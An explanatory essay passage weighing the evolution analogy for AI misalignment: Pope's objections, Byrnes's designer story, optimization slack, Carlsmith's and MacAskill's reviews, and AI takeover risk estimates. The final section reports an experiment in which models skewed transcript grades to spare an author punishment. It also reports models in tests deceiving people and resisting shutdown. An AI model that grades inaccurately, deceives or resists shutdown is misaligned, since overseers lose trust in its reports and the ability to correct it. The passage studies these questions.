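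Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the point about children in *A lot of people want kids*, part of the book's online supplement. Sperm banks have to pay donors, although someone who cared about spreading their genes would pay to donate. Between 1950 and 2023, births per woman in the most industrialised regions fell from roughly three or four to two or fewer. They also imagine a treatment that replaces all of a child's DNA with other molecular machinery, prevents every disease and leaves the child's personality unchanged. They expect most parents would eventually accept it, which suggests that people care about their children rather than their genes. An AI might care about kindness in a similar way and pursue something people would see as only a faint version of it.

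*The Evolution Argument Sucks* disputes the DNA example. If fitness meant making more copies of a molecule, animals could easily raise it by storing extra copies of their genome in every cell. They don't do this because fitness depends on spreading a trait, regardless of what encodes it. A commenter on Grace's essay thought the question had no right answer, since all the animals that selection acted on had genes made of DNA. Their history fits both "spread your DNA" and "spread your traits". A developer's instructions can be just as ambiguous in new situations, but the developer can clarify what they meant.

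### New learners in a new environment

Pope's main objection about goals, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, is that modern people were trained in the modern environment, not trained in an earlier one and then moved. Each brain starts learning at birth and continues throughout life, so people who grew up on the savannah and people who grow up in cities are separate training runs on different data. It isn't surprising that they behave differently. A better test of the argument would be to bring an adult forager from 50,000 years ago to a modern city.

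Pope says a developer would get the human result for the same reasons only by building a learner whose own rewards ignore human values, giving it billions of times as much optimisation as the process that shaped it, and leaving it unsupervised. He compares this to a car maker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, which teaches other car makers nothing useful.

Pope expects alignment methods to keep working as AI improves. He considered eight such methods alongside eleven recent advances in ability, and expected no severe conflict between any method and any advance. For example, methods designed for models trained under one rule for dividing up computing power should also work under a newer rule. A new model design might require some adjustments. However, these were ordinary advances made by people, so they are weak evidence about an AI that changes its own methods.

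Mowshowitz replied that Pope's account is not very comforting, because if a system's goals depend on its training data and conditions, developers who keep changing both may keep getting different goals. Pope answered that goals always come from training, and that developers can study training directly. Pope is right that contraception doesn't show what a finished model will do in a new setting, but the human case still shows that the same rewards can produce different behaviour in different environments. This matters most for AI agents that keep learning after release.

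### The designer who came back

Byrnes replaces evolution in the story with a demigod called Ev, who designs the human brain 100,000 years ago and wants people to be good at passing on their genes. She gives them a powerful ability to learn, along with innate drives such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food when hungry. She tests the design in Africa, makes some adjustments and leaves.

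When Ev returns in 2025, people still have the drives she gave them, but they also have ice cream, video games and social media. Some take drugs to change their appetite or attention because they dislike how she designed them. She could have predicted some of this, but hardly all of it.

| Byrnes's story | AI development |
|---|---|
| Ev | Programmers |
| The drives she designs | The rewards that programmers choose |
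| Learning during a person's life | Training |
| 100,000 years without Ev | AI systems working without detailed human approval |

This version avoids much of Pope's objection, because each person in it learns from scratch. It also shows that Ev's tests were inadequate because people changed their environment by inventing things, and each invention gave them choices that didn't exist when she tested them. An AI that can make discoveries by itself would likewise gain choices that didn't exist when its developers tested it.

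The largest difference is that Ev was away for 100,000 years, while developers can watch their systems and correct them. Optimists such as the AI researcher Beren Millidge add that people often know what they want more easily than how to get it. Someone who does not know how to make a super-plague can still oppose making one. An AI could therefore learn human preferences about things that nobody can yet do, and ask when it is unsure.

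Byrnes agrees that this works well while people take part in nearly every step. He doubts that people will stay that involved once AI systems can make discoveries and build on them without help. Developers might also manage what Ev could not and make an AI want a specific thing directly, but he sees no historical precedent for how such a goal would hold up over a long series of discoveries. He leans towards pessimism. His story makes much of the dispute a practical question of how long AI systems will work, and how much they will change, before someone checks on them.

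*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) calls this gap "optimization slack", meaning how much an inner learning process can do before the outer one corrects it. Human brains had a lot of slack, since selection could correct them only from one generation to the next. A model that gets feedback on every answer has much less, but one that chooses its own training data could have a lot. The essay suggests training one agent with frequent feedback and another with sparse feedback, then comparing how well their good behaviour carries over to new situations.

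Such an experiment would be useful, but a commenter doubted that the amount of slack would settle the argument. Pope's side might change its mind if AI training had a lot of slack. Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't be reassured by a small amount of slack, because they also doubt that people can and will use their control well. Frequent feedback can also be bad, since a model whose judge rewards flattery every minute has little slack and learns to flatter.

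### What reviewers of the book disputed

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, raises a different objection to the comparison. He points out that selection could not have made early humans want fitness, because they had no concept of it. Language models learn from human writing, so they have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training, before developers try to shape their goals. A model can understand honesty without caring about it, but developers can at least train it using a concept it already has.

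Carlsmith also thinks that an AI can be safe without having exactly the right long-term goals, as long as it follows instructions and refuses to seize power, even if its reasons are strange. Similarly, an image classifier can be useful even though it makes some mistakes that no person would make. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on this good behavior from AI systems that are smarter than people and have alien motives. His argument is most convincing for systems of intermediate ability, which he hopes can help make later ones safe.

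William MacAskill, another philosopher, wrote in a 2025 review that developers, unlike natural selection, can test a model in many situations, including ones designed to make it fail, and can partly examine its inner workings. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he rejected the book's near-certainty and put the risk of an AI takeover at, for example, 1 to 40 percent. Defenders of the book say that it uses evolution only to show that the link between training and goals is complicated. The stronger conclusion needs further premises, such as that some problems will appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built other AIs. If so, the evolutionary argument supports caution but doesn't by itself support the claim in the book's title.

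Other reviewers questioned different steps. Transformer's *Book Review* says that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain why humans keep monkeys around when getting rid of them might serve human aims better. This concerns what an AI with different goals would do to people, and it leaves open whether the AI would have such goals. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objects that the book never establishes that a capable AI must want anything.

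### Testing models directly

Changing Lanes also describes an Anthropic experiment that bears on this objection. Researchers asked models to grade transcripts and told them that the transcript's author would be punished for a negative grade. The models gave positive grades about 74 percent of the time. The researchers then repeated the task with the models, which had no memory of the first round, but said that positive grades would lead to punishment. The share of positive grades fell to 3 percent.

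The threat of punishment should not affect an accurate grade, so the models were apparently acting on something besides accuracy. That fits the book's warning that training can produce aims that interfere with the assigned task. But people can easily understand wanting to spare someone punishment, and developers may well have encouraged this by training models to avoid harm. Carlsmith sees a similar pattern in other tests. Models have deceived people and resisted being shut down, but mostly to complete a task or to pursue recognisable aims such as being helpful or harmless. He knows of no especially worrying case in which a model did so for a truly alien long-term goal.

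Carlsmith also criticises researchers who count bad behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard but don't count good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. Current models often behave well in situations that differ somewhat from their training. Soares would reply that he expects this good behaviour before a sharp left turn, so it can't distinguish his view from Carlsmith's unless the tests also cover large gains in ability.

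Researchers can still learn things from experiments that they can't learn from human evolution. The Anthropic researchers reversed one consequence and kept the task the same, whereas nobody can rerun human history with different drives or closer supervision. Researchers can also repeat a test on successive models to see if good behaviour weakens as ability grows. It is much harder to test what a model would do with a real chance to take power, because giving it that chance would be reckless and a capable model might recognise a fake one.
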